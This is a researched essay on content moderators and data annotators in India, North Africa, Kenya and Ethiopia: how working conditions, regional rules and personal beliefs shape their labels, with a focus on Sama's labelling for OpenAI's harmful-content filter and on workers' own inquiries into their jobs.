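Moderators in the Maghreb said the American platforms, which apply nearly the same rules everywhere, required them to approve pictures that were immodest by local standards. The Indian team faced much the same situation with the bikini pictures, but the Maghreb moderators said they followed the rule. The researchers could not check how often they did.

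TikTok instead adapts some of its rules to each region. Moderators told Elswah and colleagues that they had to remove a video of a woman in short sleeves if it came from a Gulf country but allow the same video from Tunisia. One had instructions to estimate how many centimetres of cleavage a video showed. A Tunisian moderator who removes the Gulf video is applying TikTok's idea of Gulf modesty, which may well be stricter than her own. A filter trained on her decisions would learn TikTok's standard.

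Rules meant to respect local culture can work against the people who live there. A woman in the Gulf might post a video of herself in short sleeves because she thinks the dress code is wrong, and a rule enforcing that code could remove it. Elswah and colleagues warn that regional rules can suppress posts about women's rights or gay people in this way.

Regional rules are also hard to remember. TikTok allowed Kenyans to post about khat, a plant that people chew as a stimulant, but banned such posts from Tanzania. Moderators repeatedly said they forgot which interpretation applied where. If a Kenyan moderator leaves up a Tanzanian video of men chewing khat, she might seem to be applying Kenya's more relaxed attitude to the plant, even if she only mixed up the two rules.

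These moderators reviewed 700 to 1,000 items a day, or 29 to 41 seconds per item in an eight-hour shift. That is more time than the Indian moderators had, but it still left little time to look anything up, such as what a slang phrase means in another country.

The survey can't show how much of the problem comes from moderators. About 58 per cent of Tamil respondents said a platform had removed or restricted something they posted, compared with 22 per cent of Kiswahili respondents, but the two groups may have written about different subjects, and software may have removed some of the posts.

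### Disgust that comes from the job

A moderator's reaction to sexual material may also come from the work itself. The Siasat Daily's *The Indian women who watch Internet's worst content so AI can moderate* summarises a 2026 Guardian report on women such as Raina Singh, who took a data annotation job and at first checked short messages for scams. Her employer later had her sort pornography for hours at a time. When she objected, she was told that this counted as data annotation, which was the work named in her contract. She said the idea of sex began to disgust her and still made her feel sick a year after she left.

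Monsumi Murmu, by contrast, felt "blank" and was no longer shocked after some months of classifying at least 800 videos and images a day, many of them violent or sexual. According to the Guardian article, which Digitpatrox reposted, she sped up a video of men attacking a woman because her job required her to watch to the end.

A moderator who has come to feel disgust at sex in general might mark harmless pictures as violations, and one who has gone numb might miss violations that would once have alarmed her. The reports don't cover whether either woman's labels changed. But if Singh had started to reject mild pictures, a client might have blamed her upbringing, even though her disgust came from the job.

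Employers also influenced how moderators talked about their work. When Singh complained about reviewing child abuse material, a manager told her that it was "God's work". Elswah and colleagues interviewed moderators whose trainers had told them they were the "Internet Police". Some of Sana Ahmad's interviewees repeated their managers' claim that the job was necessary to protect the world from harmful content. Religious language or talk of duty, like that of some moderators in Manila, may therefore come partly from management.

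### Telling the explanations apart

The evidence that working conditions affect moderators' decisions is stronger than the evidence that Indian culture does, because Chatterjee and colleagues watched moderators skip an action that took too long. The people who blamed culture saw only the decisions and had to guess at the reasons. But time pressure alone doesn't easily explain why sexual content comes up so often in their complaints, since moderators are presumably just as rushed when they review spam.

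Perhaps time pressure and vague rules largely determine how many mistakes moderators make, while upbringing influences which kind. When a guideline doesn't define "suggestive", moderators can most easily use the idea they grew up with. Surveys that find different moral values in different regions make the influence of upbringing more plausible, but they don't show what people do under a quota.

The test suggested for Manila and Iowa would also work with teams in Hyderabad and Texas and swimwear that the rules allow, but a platform would have to vary the working conditions as well. It could start by giving both teams the same training and the same quota. Other groups in each city could then have twice as much time, or an extra sentence in the guideline to say that ordinary swimwear is fine. If the Hyderabad team removed a lot of permitted swimwear, the likely results would depend on the reason:

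| Why the Hyderabad team removes the pictures | Texas team under the same quota | Hyderabad team with twice the time | Hyderabad team with the extra sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| They firmly believe the pictures are indecent | Removes fewer | Little change | Some removals continue, especially if nobody checks |
| They misjudge what the client wants | Removes fewer | Little change | Removals nearly stop |
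| They are rushed and follow the software's flags | Removes about as many | Removals fall | Little change |
| The rule confuses everyone | Removes about as many | Little change | Removals fall |

Both explanations would be partly right if extra time reduced removals in Hyderabad while the Texas team removed few pictures at any speed. The Hyderabad moderators would probably have disapproved of the pictures at first, or misjudged the client, and corrected themselves once they had time to think. To find out which, the platform could ask them what they thought the rule meant and, separately, what they thought of the pictures.

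Outsourcing firms could find part of the answer in records they already keep. Kirit's firm produced a quality report every day. If such reports listed mistakes by type of content, a firm could check whether wrongful removals of swimwear rose after a client raised the daily target and fell after the client clarified the rule.

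## Testimony from Kenyans who labelled harmful content for AI safety systems

Outsourcing firms rarely publish such records, so most of what outsiders know about some labelling projects comes from the people who worked on them. The best-known example is the work Sama's employees in Nairobi did for OpenAI between November 2021 and March 2022. OpenAI sent them tens of thousands of text passages, many describing murder, child abuse or suicide, and they sorted them into categories. OpenAI used the labels to build a filter for harmful text, which later became part of ChatGPT.

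Perrigo's TIME article *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023) made the project public. He had interviewed four of the workers and read hundreds of pages of the two companies' internal documents. Six months later, three former employees spoke under their own names in The Wall Street Journal's podcast *The Hidden Workforce That Helped Filter Violence and Abuse Out of ChatGPT* (2023). Alex Kairu had labelled violent passages, Mophat Okinyi had labelled sexual ones, and Bill Mulinya had led a team. Sama stopped doing this kind of work in March 2023, a month before Muldoon and colleagues began their fieldwork there, so the researchers could not observe it.

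### From passages to a filter

A filter of this kind is a program that estimates how likely a text is to belong to each of several categories. It learns from passages that people have labelled. Whenever its estimate differs from the label, the training procedure adjusts the program slightly. After many thousands of passages, the program can estimate the category of texts that nobody has labelled. A developer can use it to check a chatbot's answer before the user sees it, or to remove harmful text from the training data of later models.

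OpenAI's categories appear in a paper by its own staff, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*:

| Category | Undesired | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | Erotic text, sexual acts that could be illegal, anything sexual involving minors | Medical or sex education material |
| Hateful content | Derogatory stereotypes, support for hateful statements, threats against a group | Neutral mentions of a group, hateful remarks quoted in order to comment on them |
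| Violence | Threats, support for violence, extremely graphic descriptions | Neutral descriptions of violence in context |
| Self-harm | Graphic descriptions or support | None listed |
| Harassment | Text that someone could use to torment a person | None listed |

The paper refers only to OpenAI's "data vendors". The Wall Street Journal treats the paper as an account of the project at Sama. Perrigo describes three teams there, for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, which match the first three categories. But the workers in Nairobi may have used an earlier list.

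A filter learns from the pattern of labels, not from the annotators' reasons. An early version of one filter treated the phrase "all immigrants" on its own as hateful, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples that contained it were hateful. The filter could have learned this even if all of those labels were correct and no annotator believed the phrase itself was hateful.

Annotators' own morals can affect how they apply some of the boundaries in the table. For example, one annotator might label a passage from a frank leaflet on contraception as sex education, while another labels it as erotic because she thinks nobody should write about sex so openly. If enough annotators on the team shared her view, the filter would learn to block frank medical advice.

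A similar disagreement over another boundary would have had no effect on the filter. According to a footnote in the paper, "illegal" sexual acts were mostly those illegal in the United States. Sex between men is illegal in Kenya but not in the United States, so an annotator in Nairobi who read an erotic story about two men would have needed to know which country's law the rule referred to. For sexual content, though, the finished filter gave only two estimates, one for sexual content in general and one for sexual content involving minors, so either label would have trained it the same way.

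Markov and colleagues wanted annotators to use as little of their own judgment as possible. They write that imprecise instructions produced inconsistent labels, which made the model harder to train. OpenAI therefore held regular sessions to review unclear passages and those that annotators and the company's own auditors disagreed on, then rewrote the instructions with more examples. The auditors measured quality by treating their own labels as correct.

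Annotators' doubts could influence the rules through these sessions. A worker who kept labelling the contraception leaflet as erotic might have prompted OpenAI to add a sentence about such leaflets, though it would probably have contradicted her label. Markov and colleagues give no example of an annotator changing an auditor's mind, but they acknowledge that disagreement can be informative and that settling it by majority vote can silence minorities.

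OpenAI also chose some passages because its current filter was most uncertain about them, putting the chance that they were harmful near 50 per cent. It chose others because the filter rated them as likely to be harmful. In one experiment, about 40 per cent of the passages chosen by combining these methods received at least one undesired label, compared with 3.4 per cent of passages chosen at random. If the Nairobi teams received batches like these, they were given an unusually high share of both horrible and unclear passages.

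### Seventy passages a shift, or 250

Three employees told Perrigo that Sama expected them to read and label between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. A Sama spokesperson said the figure was 70. Without breaks, the workers' figures allow about 2 to 3.5 minutes per passage, and Sama's allows nearly 8.

The passages ranged from about 100 words to well over 1,000. At 250 words a minute, a 1,000-word passage takes four minutes to read. By Sama's figure, a worker would then have almost four more minutes to decide on a label. By the workers' figures, she could finish the passage only by saving time on shorter ones, and might stop reading once she had seen enough to choose a category. That would matter most for passages whose ending changes their meaning, such as an article that opens with a racist speech and then criticises it.

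Okinyi gave a much higher number in Rowe's *Kenya* (2023), a Guardian article: up to 700 passages a day, or one every 46 seconds. The numbers may describe different months, since the podcast reports that the first passages were no more than two sentences long and later ones ran to five or six paragraphs. A worker could get through 700 of the short passages in a day, but probably not 700 of the long ones. Sama may also have been giving a target, while the workers described what they actually did.

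OpenAI said it set no productivity targets and left Sama to manage pay. The workers could earn a commission for accuracy and speed, so a worker who stopped to think about a difficult passage risked losing money. The same was true in the Indian firms where Chandhiramowuli and colleagues watched annotators skip unclear products.

### A question about consent

Workers have described few of the distinctions they had to draw. Mulinya mentioned subcategories of sexual content, such as incest. Perrigo describes only one unclear passage in detail, a pornographic story about Robin, Batman's sidekick. Robin does not consent to sex at first but later appears to take part willingly. In early March 2022, a Sama employee asked OpenAI's researchers whether this counted as sexual violence. The document with her question contains no answer, and OpenAI declined to comment.

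The employee's question was moral as well as technical. She may have thought that a rape remains a rape whatever the victim does afterwards and wondered whether OpenAI agreed, or she may have had no settled view. Perrigo could not find out which, because she did not respond to his interview request. Like the team that counted vehicles in Buenos Aires, she asked someone above her instead of deciding alone. This shows that Sama workers could raise doubts about a label, at least some of the time.

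The missing answer is weaker evidence that OpenAI ignored such doubts. Sama had already decided to end the project and delivered its last labels that month, so the researchers may have stopped replying. Her question would also have mattered less than it seemed to, because under the categories in the published paper, the filter would have learned to block the story as sexual content with or without consent. The characters' ages could have made a difference, since the filter made a separate estimate for sexual content involving minors.

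Workers could label most passages without asking for guidance. A worker in Nairobi and a researcher in San Francisco would both call a description of a child's rape harmful, so readers can't tell from the label whose morals it reflects. This may be why workers who are bitter about the job seldom object to the labels. Okinyi told The Wall Street Journal that he was very proud of having helped to make ChatGPT safe, but he wondered whether the work had been worth what he received for it. Richard Mathenge, a team leader, told the technology writer Kantrowitz that he and his colleagues were also proud.

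At first, the workers did not know that their client was OpenAI and were not sure what they were building. That limits what we can infer from their pride about their decisions at the time. An annotator who knew that a filter would hide similar text might hesitate over a passage in which a teenager describes cutting herself and asks for help. Without that knowledge, she could only judge whether the passage fitted the category.

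### An objection that ended a project

In February 2022, Sama began a separate pilot to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI. According to a billing document that Perrigo saw, some of the 1,400 images it delivered carried OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. Sama said that OpenAI had added instructions about illegal categories after the work began. It said that Sama's East Africa team "raised concerns to our executives right away", and that the company then ended all its work for OpenAI. OpenAI replied that there had been a miscommunication, that it never wanted such images, and that it had not opened them.

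If Sama's version is right, this is the most effective objection in the testimony. It concerned what the team had to collect, not what a label meant. The same was true in Buenos Aires, where workers objected to photographing their relatives' identity cards. The Nairobi team could also cite the law, and a legal objection is easier to raise than a private feeling that a category is wrong.

The workers who labelled text heard other explanations. Four employees told Perrigo that managers attributed the cancellation to an earlier TIME article about Sama's moderation for Facebook. One recalled hearing that Sama did not want to expose its staff to such content again. "We replied that for us, it was a way to provide for our families," the employee said. Some of the labellers lost their jobs, and most moved to lower-paid work.

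OpenAI also said in that reply that it understood workers could opt out of any work without a penalty, and Markov and colleagues write that annotators had the right to opt out at any time. But workers received a monthly bonus of about 70 dollars for explicit content, on top of a basic salary of about 170 dollars. Anyone who opted out would presumably have lost the bonus, so refusing would have been hardest for those who most needed the money, as on the Venezuelan platforms.

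### Testimony given in a dispute

In July 2023, Okinyi, Kairu, Mulinya and Mathenge petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate Sama and OpenAI. They asked for laws that would regulate the outsourcing of harmful work and recognise exposure to harmful content as an occupational hazard, according to Citizen Digital's *Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation*. They also complained that Sama's temporary contracts had not properly described the work, Truthout reports. None of these demands concerned the labelling categories or the guideline.

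Sama told The Standard that it had left content moderation and never completed its pilot project with OpenAI (*Parliament told to investigate AI firm working conditions*). OpenAI told the podcast that such work should be done "humanely and willingly" and that the workers' efforts had been immensely valuable.

The Kenyan lawsuits concern Facebook moderation, not the OpenAI project. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Meta and Sama in 2022, and about 185 others followed in 2023. They allege poor conditions, unfair dismissal and damage to their mental health. Meta argued that it was not their employer and could not be sued in Kenya, but the Court of Appeal disagreed in 2024, according to TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions*. The larger case returned to the labour court on 19 October 2026, as Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute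 to court* (2026) reports.

Kenya has also considered new rules. One proposal, summarised in Radio Generation's *data annotation news*, would require AI companies and outsourcing firms to meet duty-of-care standards on safety, fair treatment and wellbeing. A separate bill, which had not passed the National Assembly by July 2026, would change the legal definition of an employee. A union leader complained in The Standard's *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections* that the bill left out people at outsourcing firms.

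These disputes affect what people choose to say. A worker seeking compensation or a new law has good reason to describe nightmares, low pay and the lack of warnings. He has little reason to explain how he told a threat from a joke, and good reason not to admit that he sometimes guessed. Journalists also asked mostly about harm. The shortage of testimony about judgment therefore doesn't show that the work required little judgment.

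Workers also face pressure to keep quiet. All four of Perrigo's interviewees asked to remain anonymous because they feared for their livelihoods. Sama has told reporters that the court asked both sides in the moderators' case not to discuss it with the media, according to *I was a content moderator for Facebook*, a former moderator's article archived by News Sniffer.

People were also recalling the work afterwards, in some cases more than a year later. They are likely to remember the worst passages best, and those were probably among the easiest to label. The documents Perrigo saw are more reliable on such points because staff wrote them during the project. The question about Robin comes from those documents, and nobody mentions it in the interviews. But the workers' memories are the only source on what it was like to make these decisions all day, since neither company has published an account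 of it.

### Protest footage and answers in Kiswahili

In later testimony, Kenyan workers said more about tasks they thought did not fit. Much of this testimony comes from members of the Data Labelers Association, which annotators in Nairobi founded to campaign for better pay and conditions. The association had about 800 members when AFP interviewed its vice-president, Ephantus Kanyugi, who had outlined the wounds of dead people in photographs.

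Its president, Joan Kinyua, also started as an annotator. She and Kanyugi both worked for Remotasks, a platform owned by the American company Scale AI. Kanyugi told CBS News that the platform closed workers' accounts just before payday and accused them of breaking a policy, and workers said they had no way to complain. The company replied that it had paid for all work that followed its guidelines.

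In a written interview in *AISW #105*, a 2026 issue of a newsletter about AI, Karen asked Kinyua whether she had ever had to handle questions that did not fit Kenyan values or ways of thinking. Kinyua said that instructions sometimes contained assumptions that did not match the local context, but that annotators had to follow them strictly.

She gave the example of protest footage, which a task could present in a way that suggested the country was unsafe, while local people often saw protesters with legitimate grievances. She did not name the client or give the wording of the labels.

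Suppose the footage shows young people marching against a new tax while police fire tear gas, and the annotator has to choose between "safe" and "unrest". Kinyua could truthfully choose "unrest", but she objects that the client has asked only about danger and left no place to record why people are marching. An American annotator would choose the same label, so a researcher comparing the two would find agreement and miss her objection.

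Kinyua was speaking as an advocate and answering a question that invited this kind of example, so her view of protests may not be typical of the people who do such tasks. Kenyans disagree about protests, and a shopkeeper whose windows were broken during the march might think "unrest" too mild a word. But he would have no way to record his view either, so her point about the missing information holds whichever of them is right about the march.

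In the other task, Kinyua asked a language model a question in Kiswahili and selected the answer that fitted it best. She felt that the model depended heavily on her judgment and understanding of context. The answers could be ambiguous, irrelevant or too general, so she had to pay close attention. In this one interview, she recalls following instructions she disagreed with in some tasks and using her own judgment in this one, where the client apparently wanted it.

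A preference label might not capture all of a rater's judgment, even when the client wants it. Suppose a user asks in Kiswahili whether she should help pay her cousin's school fees when she is behind on her own rent. The rater compares two answers that both advise the user to put herself first, one curtly and one kindly. If the rater believes the family should meet and share the cost, she will choose the kind answer as the better of the two. The label won't show that she thought both were wrong, and a reward model trained on many such labels would learn to favour kindly worded advice to put oneself first.

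### Losing pay over unclear posts

Some moderators say they lost money when they could not tell how to classify a post. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026) draws on direct contact with workers and a confidential survey shared in encrypted Telegram and WhatsApp groups. The article doesn't give the number of respondents, and people who answer such a survey may well have more complaints than those who ignore it. Vivian (a pseudonym), a former moderator in Nairobi, said that disagreeing with an automated quality assessment could affect a worker's bonus, shifts and job security. Workers had little chance to appeal a score.

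The most detailed account of a moral judgment comes from Aman, a moderator from Tigray, the region of northern Ethiopia where a war began in 2020. He had to assess large amounts of material about that war. He said the system began to flag very ambiguous posts, which affected moderators' competency scores and bonuses. AlgorithmWatch adds that the line between hate speech and news reporting was often unclear, but moderators had to choose instantly between two options in the system.

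Such a choice can be hard, for example with an invented post that pairs a photograph of a burned farmhouse with a caption in Tigrinya, the main language of Tigray: "Look what they did. Do not forget their names." The caption could be a plea for justice, and the picture may be the only evidence of a crime. But the caption could also be calling for revenge on the families of those responsible. A moderator from the region is more likely than anyone else in the office to recognise the names and to know whether people there have used the same words before an attack.

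A moderator may also recognise friends or relatives in the material he reviews. Hellerstein describes a Sama moderator, whom she calls Wabe, who saw his friends' faces in the material only weeks after he started (*In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*, 2023). Noema's *The Human Cost Of Our AI-Driven Future* describes a moderator from Tigray named Abrha who came across his cousin's body in material he was moderating.

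It isn't obvious how such closeness affects a moderator's decisions. A man who has just seen his cousin's body might remove every similar picture to spare other families, or leave them up so that the world finds out. He might be harsher on the other side's posts than on his own side's, or overcompensate because he knows that colleagues suspect him of bias. Aman said that the work could make moderators afraid for their own safety and that of their families, which might make some reluctant to remove an armed group's posts. None of the three accounts describes how the moderator decided what to do with a particular post.

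Wrongly leaving a post up or wrongly removing it could be serious. In another case in Nairobi, a Kenyan organisation and two Ethiopians accuse Meta of failing to act on hateful posts. But a moderator who removed the picture of the farmhouse might have hidden evidence of a war crime. If the quality check accepted only one answer for such a post, Aman's doubt could only cost him money. A third, penalty-free option for unclear posts would have let him pass on what he knew about the names and the caption to someone with more time.

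## Research written by the workers themselves: the Data Workers' Inquiry

In a worker inquiry, people who do a job choose the research questions, put them to their colleagues and publish what they find. The Kenyan labellers who spoke to journalists, by contrast, answered other people's questions. The Data Workers' Inquiry, which released its first works in 2024, supports inquiries by annotators, moderators and people who pose as chatbots. The project chose these workers partly because they were already trying to change their work.

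### From Marx's questionnaire to comics and podcasts

In 1880, Karl Marx published 100 questions for French workers about their daily conditions. He believed that only the workers could fully describe these conditions, and that they would have to improve things themselves rather than wait for outside saviours. He also hoped answering the questions would make them more politically aware. Trotskyists and operaismo, an Italian Marxist movement, later took up the method, and in 1999 a collective called Kolinko used it in call centres.

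*Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers' Epistemic Authority in AI Research* (2025), by Miceli, Dinika and colleagues, explains how they adapted workers' inquiry for people who work on AI. They combined it with participatory action research, in which the people under study help design the research and use the results to improve their situation.

The project began at the Weizenbaum Institute and the Technical University, both in Berlin, and at the independent Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Milagros Miceli, who leads the project, had earlier studied annotators in Sofia and Buenos Aires. In an interview with Dachwitz for *The hidden workers behind AI tell their stories*, she said she had interviewed around 100 data workers but would never know how it felt to depend on the job. She said workers who interview their colleagues know what to ask and quickly win their trust.

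Between 2023 and 2025, 25 workers from ten countries produced 21 works, including reports, comics, podcasts, films and zines (small magazines). Most deal with topics Marx asked about, such as pay, hours and treatment by managers. Evidence about moral judgment often appears in passing, in a paragraph about a staff meeting or an argument over a bonus.

### Who becomes an author, and who edits

The organisers recruited through contacts they had built up over years. Candidates had to be data workers who had taken some part in organising their colleagues. The organisers offered them 50 to 70 hours of work over two to three months at 35 euros an hour (1,750 to 2,450 euros in total), about the hourly pay of a new researcher at a German university. Sama's moderators in Nairobi started on about 1.50 US dollars an hour, according to Gebrekidan (2024) in *Content moderation*, one of the project's reports.

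Authors choose their subject and format, interview their colleagues and own the result. The organisers train them in research methods, help them refine their angle, and give each an adviser and a budget for paying interviewees and illustrators. Local lawyers check every work before publication.

Authors can also hide their identity. Three moderators in Germany wanted to name Meta and their employer, Telus Digital, in a podcast, although they had signed strict nondisclosure agreements. They recorded it in German so that nobody would recognise their accents in English, and the producers distorted their voices.

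Some authors needed a lot of editorial help. Botlhokwa Ranta, a South African who had moderated Facebook posts at Sama, collected many interviews for a zine but struggled to turn them into a story. The organisers helped her structure it and, with her agreement, hired a copyeditor, so a reader can't tell which emphases were hers.

Prefaces from different years also closely resemble one another. Gebrekidan writes that companies deliberately fragment the work and call it "easy", so people think of data workers as low-skilled. Asia (2025), in *The Quiet Cost of Emotional Labor*, makes the same points in the same order but uses "simple" instead of "easy". Both then say that the project aims to prevent further violations, establish the facts and foster solidarity. The same five people edited both works. They may have supplied a template for the preface, which would be harmless, but an editor's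 phrases could also be in the main text.

### One moderation team, two sides of a war

Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan started moderating Facebook posts at Sama in March 2021 and lost her job in the mass layoffs of 2023. Her written report draws on her own experience and on interviews and questionnaires with more than 15 people, mostly former colleagues, whom she gives pseudonyms. Much of the report is about trauma and addiction, but her chapter on the war in Tigray, which began in November 2020, describes a team whose members disagreed about what counted as hate speech while their peoples were fighting each other.

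A group of "experts" in Dublin issued the rules and sent changes to a subject matter expert and a quality analyst in Nairobi, who passed them on to the moderators. Sama treated about 38 moderators of Amharic and Tigrinya as a single Ethiopian team, although the war had set speakers of the two languages against each other. Every two weeks, the team held a calibration session to discuss posts its members had disagreed on. Gebrekidan calls these sessions "another war zone". She says bias over the hate speech policies caused the arguments, some of which Sama's management could not resolve.

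At the alignment meetings in Sofia, annotators who had outlined a dent differently learned the right way to do it. The Ethiopian team also had a written policy, an analyst and regular meetings, but these did not produce agreement, perhaps because a wrong decision could put members' own relatives in danger.

An invented post shows how such an argument could go, though Gebrekidan doesn't describe a particular one. Someone writes in Amharic, "They live on our street and send our sons' names to the enemy. You know the houses." A moderator from Tigray thinks the author is sending a mob to the homes of Tigrayan families. Her colleague, whose brother is in the Ethiopian army, thinks it is a warning about informers. The post doesn't name an ethnic group or ask anyone to do anything, so a rule against calls for ethnic violence doesn't clearly cover it.

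The two moderators disagree about what the author probably intended, and each has a reason to fear a different mistake. Both understand the language and know the kind of street the author means. Unlike the annotators who disagreed about the flat for vegetarians, neither lacks a fact that the other could supply.

One of them still has to decide. Moderators had 50 seconds for each post, and anyone whose accuracy fell below 90 per cent lost Sama's quarterly bonus of 100 dollars. If the analyst sided with the soldier's brother, the Tigrayan moderator would presumably lose points for her reading.

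The team's make-up could also have affected the outcome. Sama hired 14 Amharic-speaking moderators in 2019, but hired its first eight Tigrinya speakers only in March 2021 and another 12 in 2022. If the team had decided on a post by vote in the spring of 2021, and everyone had voted with their language group, the Amharic speakers would have won 14 to 8. A year or so later, they would have lost 20 to 14, assuming nobody had left. Gebrekidan doesn't mention any votes, and language is a poor guide to anyone's loyalties. But when moderators from the same country disagree, the "local" view in the labels may depend on whom the outsourcing firm has hired.

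Sama's client also used the Ethiopian team's decisions to train its automatic filters, so the filters could have learned one side's idea of a threat and applied it to other posts.

Gebrekidan's report describes the war largely from a Tigrayan point of view. In *Mental Health In Content Moderation*, published under the name Fasica Berhane, she writes that moderating posts about one's own community in a crisis adds to the burden of the job. She interviewed an Amharic-language moderator, but the passages she quotes from him are about graphic videos and pay. He might have remembered the same meetings as attempts by Tigrayan colleagues to delete fair criticism of their region's leaders. She also says that Sama hired the first Tigrinya speakers a year after the war started, but by her own dates it was four months.

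She also does not discuss whether anyone broke the rules for moral reasons. She writes that the world ignored atrocities in Tigray, where the authorities had cut off the internet, and that moderators had to delete gruesome footage of the war before it spread. A Tigrayan moderator who wanted the world to see what was happening therefore had a strong reason to leave some of that footage up. Perhaps nobody did. But she was a colleague collecting stories for publication, so both she and any moderator who had done it would have had good reason to avoid the subject.

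Some of the moral anger in the report is about content whose label was not in dispute. Ajab Gatoni, a Kenyan mother, reviewed videos of adults abusing children, which she and Facebook would have agreed broke the rules. She was upset that she could do nothing for the child except process the video and go on to the next one, and that the same videos kept coming back.

### Writing love letters that he considered lies

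Michael Geoffrey Asia objected to the instructions themselves. He had trained in air cargo but could not find work in aviation, so he labelled data at Sama in Nairobi and then took a second job as a "text chat operator" for New Media Services. His essay about the chat job draws on his own experience and interviews with seven colleagues.

The job was to exchange romantic and sexual messages with paying strangers while pretending to be someone else. He usually played three to five characters, such as a lesbian student in California or a gay man in Florida, and earned five US cents a message. Several workers took turns playing the same character, and the customer was not supposed to notice the change. When he took over, he read the earlier messages to learn who he was supposed to be. Sometimes that was the only way to find out the character's sex or race.

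The company therefore needed its workers to be interchangeable. If one worker thought a married customer should talk to his wife and another thought he should leave her, the character they shared could not give both opinions. Asia could use his imagination freely, as long as it kept the customer writing. He could not tell the customer anything true about himself, and he had no way to refuse or skip a conversation.

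His religion had taught him that intimacy was sacred and that deception harmed both the liar and the person deceived. He helped run services at his church, where he felt he was "dying of guilt". A nondisclosure agreement stopped him from explaining the job to his wife, who slept in the same room while he worked and thought he was answering technical support requests. He carried on because he had bills to pay.

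Observers in Sofia couldn't tell whether annotators who applied a label without complaint agreed with it. Asia did not agree, but his messages would not have shown it. A supervisor looking at his speed and output would have seen a productive worker, and a researcher reading the messages might have concluded that he enjoyed flirting. Only his own account reveals the conflict, which is a strong argument for letting workers write about their jobs.

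His work differed from annotation because he wrote messages and nobody asked him to judge them. He suspected that the company was using the chats to train AI companions, or that customers thought they were already talking to one, but the company never confirmed either. If he was right about the training, a chatbot may have learned to say "I love you" from him, even though he thought it was wrong to say it. The training data would reflect what the company wanted and how well he could supply it, but not his own views on love or honesty.

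According to the Data Workers' Inquiry, two workers in France made a comic about their work posing as chatbots for Scale AI, which owns Remotasks.

Asia's reasons for hating the job were also mixed. As a straight man, he was revolted when men asked him for sex and he had to answer as a willing woman. A gay colleague might have minded only the lying, and an atheist might have minded it as much as Asia did. One colleague he interviewed, who also served in a church, said the job had damaged her ministry, and another had come to believe that love was fake.

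Asia also started to defend the character without thinking. The platform sometimes checked that its workers were human, and he once replied by insisting that he was a real woman, with periods and a dating history.

Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, reports that Asia spent his day shifts annotating pornography frame by frame. A devout man doing this work could well let his beliefs influence some labels, for instance by treating a kiss as a sexual act. The essay concentrates on the chats, though, where the instructions left him no such choice.

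### Faith as strain and as comfort

Religion made the work harder for some of Gebrekidan's interviewees as well. Chukwu Akinyemi, a Nigerian who grew up in the church, says that years of reviewing pornography left him addicted to it, and he now calls himself "a wicked man". A colleague without his upbringing might have developed the same habit but felt less ashamed.

*Inside the hidden battles of Africa's gig workers*, published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, describes other moderators, in Kenya, who immersed themselves in religion to cope with the job, much as Lester did in Manila. The same belief could console a moderator after a shift and also give him a standard that he feels he has failed to meet.

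Akinyemi doesn't say that his faith affected which posts he removed, and Asia typed what the job required. In their accounts, faith mainly affected how they felt about themselves. This is only weak evidence against the idea that devout workers impose their beliefs on the data, because neither man was trying to explain how he made decisions.

### A zine, a film and a comic

Ranta's zine, *The Unknown Women of Content Moderation* (2024), tells the stories of eight African women, including her own. She calls moderators "the police officers of the internet". Trainers had used almost the same phrase with some of the moderators Elswah and colleagues interviewed, so Ranta may have picked it up at work. The comparison fits one view of the job, in which moderators, like police officers, can enforce rules they didn't write or don't agree with.

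Two months after Ranta moved to Nairobi, her sister died. She found the posts unbearable and asked to work on a different kind of content, but her supervisors refused because the team needed the hours. Grief might make a moderator delete a video of a stranger's death that she would have left up a month earlier, or hurry past it and approve it by mistake. Ranta writes about how the company treated her and doesn't say whether her decisions changed.

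She also had more to lose than a Kenyan colleague. Miceli and colleagues note that the women in the zine depended on work visas. A migrant who lost her job after arguing with an analyst about a label could also lose her right to stay in the country. Her silence in a meeting would therefore be especially weak evidence that she agreed.

Richard Mathenge led a team on Sama's project for OpenAI. His documentary, *Data Workers Organizing* (2024), explores the problems at Sama that led to the African Content Moderators Union. More than 150 moderators announced the union in spring 2023, according to Tech Policy Press' *Checking on the Progress of Content Moderators in Africa*, and it campaigns for better pay and conditions. A union could also ask for a say in the guidelines, or for a way to contest an analyst's ruling without losing a bonus. To do this for a team like the Ethiopian one, it would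 first have to decide which members to back.

Wilington Shitawa had been an annotator and a quality analyst, and had worked for both Sama and CloudFactory, another outsourcing firm in Nairobi. He based his comic, *Click Captives* (2024), on his own experience and interviews with three colleagues who had also worked for both firms. It follows two friends from the city's slums who take these jobs hoping for a better future and find long hours and low pay. Shitawa chose a comic to warn young people who might apply.

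He sees the similarities between the two firms as a sign of "coordinated exploitation". They could equally result from competition, since both firms hired from the same pool of unemployed young people and had to keep their prices low for foreign clients. His account of the comic doesn't cover disputed labels, although a quality analyst would have seen many and had to settle some. A story about marking colleagues' answers wrong while sometimes privately thinking they were right would have been very useful here, but harder to tell in a comic meant to unite workers against their employers.

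### What colleagues notice and what visitors notice

A visitor would have had difficulty discovering Asia's guilt or the arguments in the Ethiopian team. Sama kept its Facebook moderators in a separate building and, by Gebrekidan's account, warned its staff not to talk to journalists. A former colleague already knew about the meetings and who to ask about them.

Visiting researchers have been better than the workers at noticing small routines. They saw Indian annotators skip unclear products and a moderator delete whatever the software had highlighted. People who do such things all day may not think them worth mentioning. A moderator who interviews another moderator also has little reason to ask how the guideline defines "hate speech", because both have known the definition for years.

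This may be why the reports by Gebrekidan and Asia contain many vivid accounts of suffering but few examples of difficult decisions. Nondisclosure agreements are another likely reason, since a former moderator takes a greater legal risk by publishing a client's rules than by describing her insomnia.

Outsiders can also notice moral conflicts. Miceli told Dachwitz about refugees from the Syrian war who labelled satellite images for surveillance drones. They suspected that the images showed their own region. If they were right, a worker who recognised a road could have labelled the buildings along it more accurately than a stranger, but the more accurate her labels were, the more she might have endangered the people who still lived there. She would have had a moral reason to make mistakes on purpose. Miceli didn't say whether anyone did.

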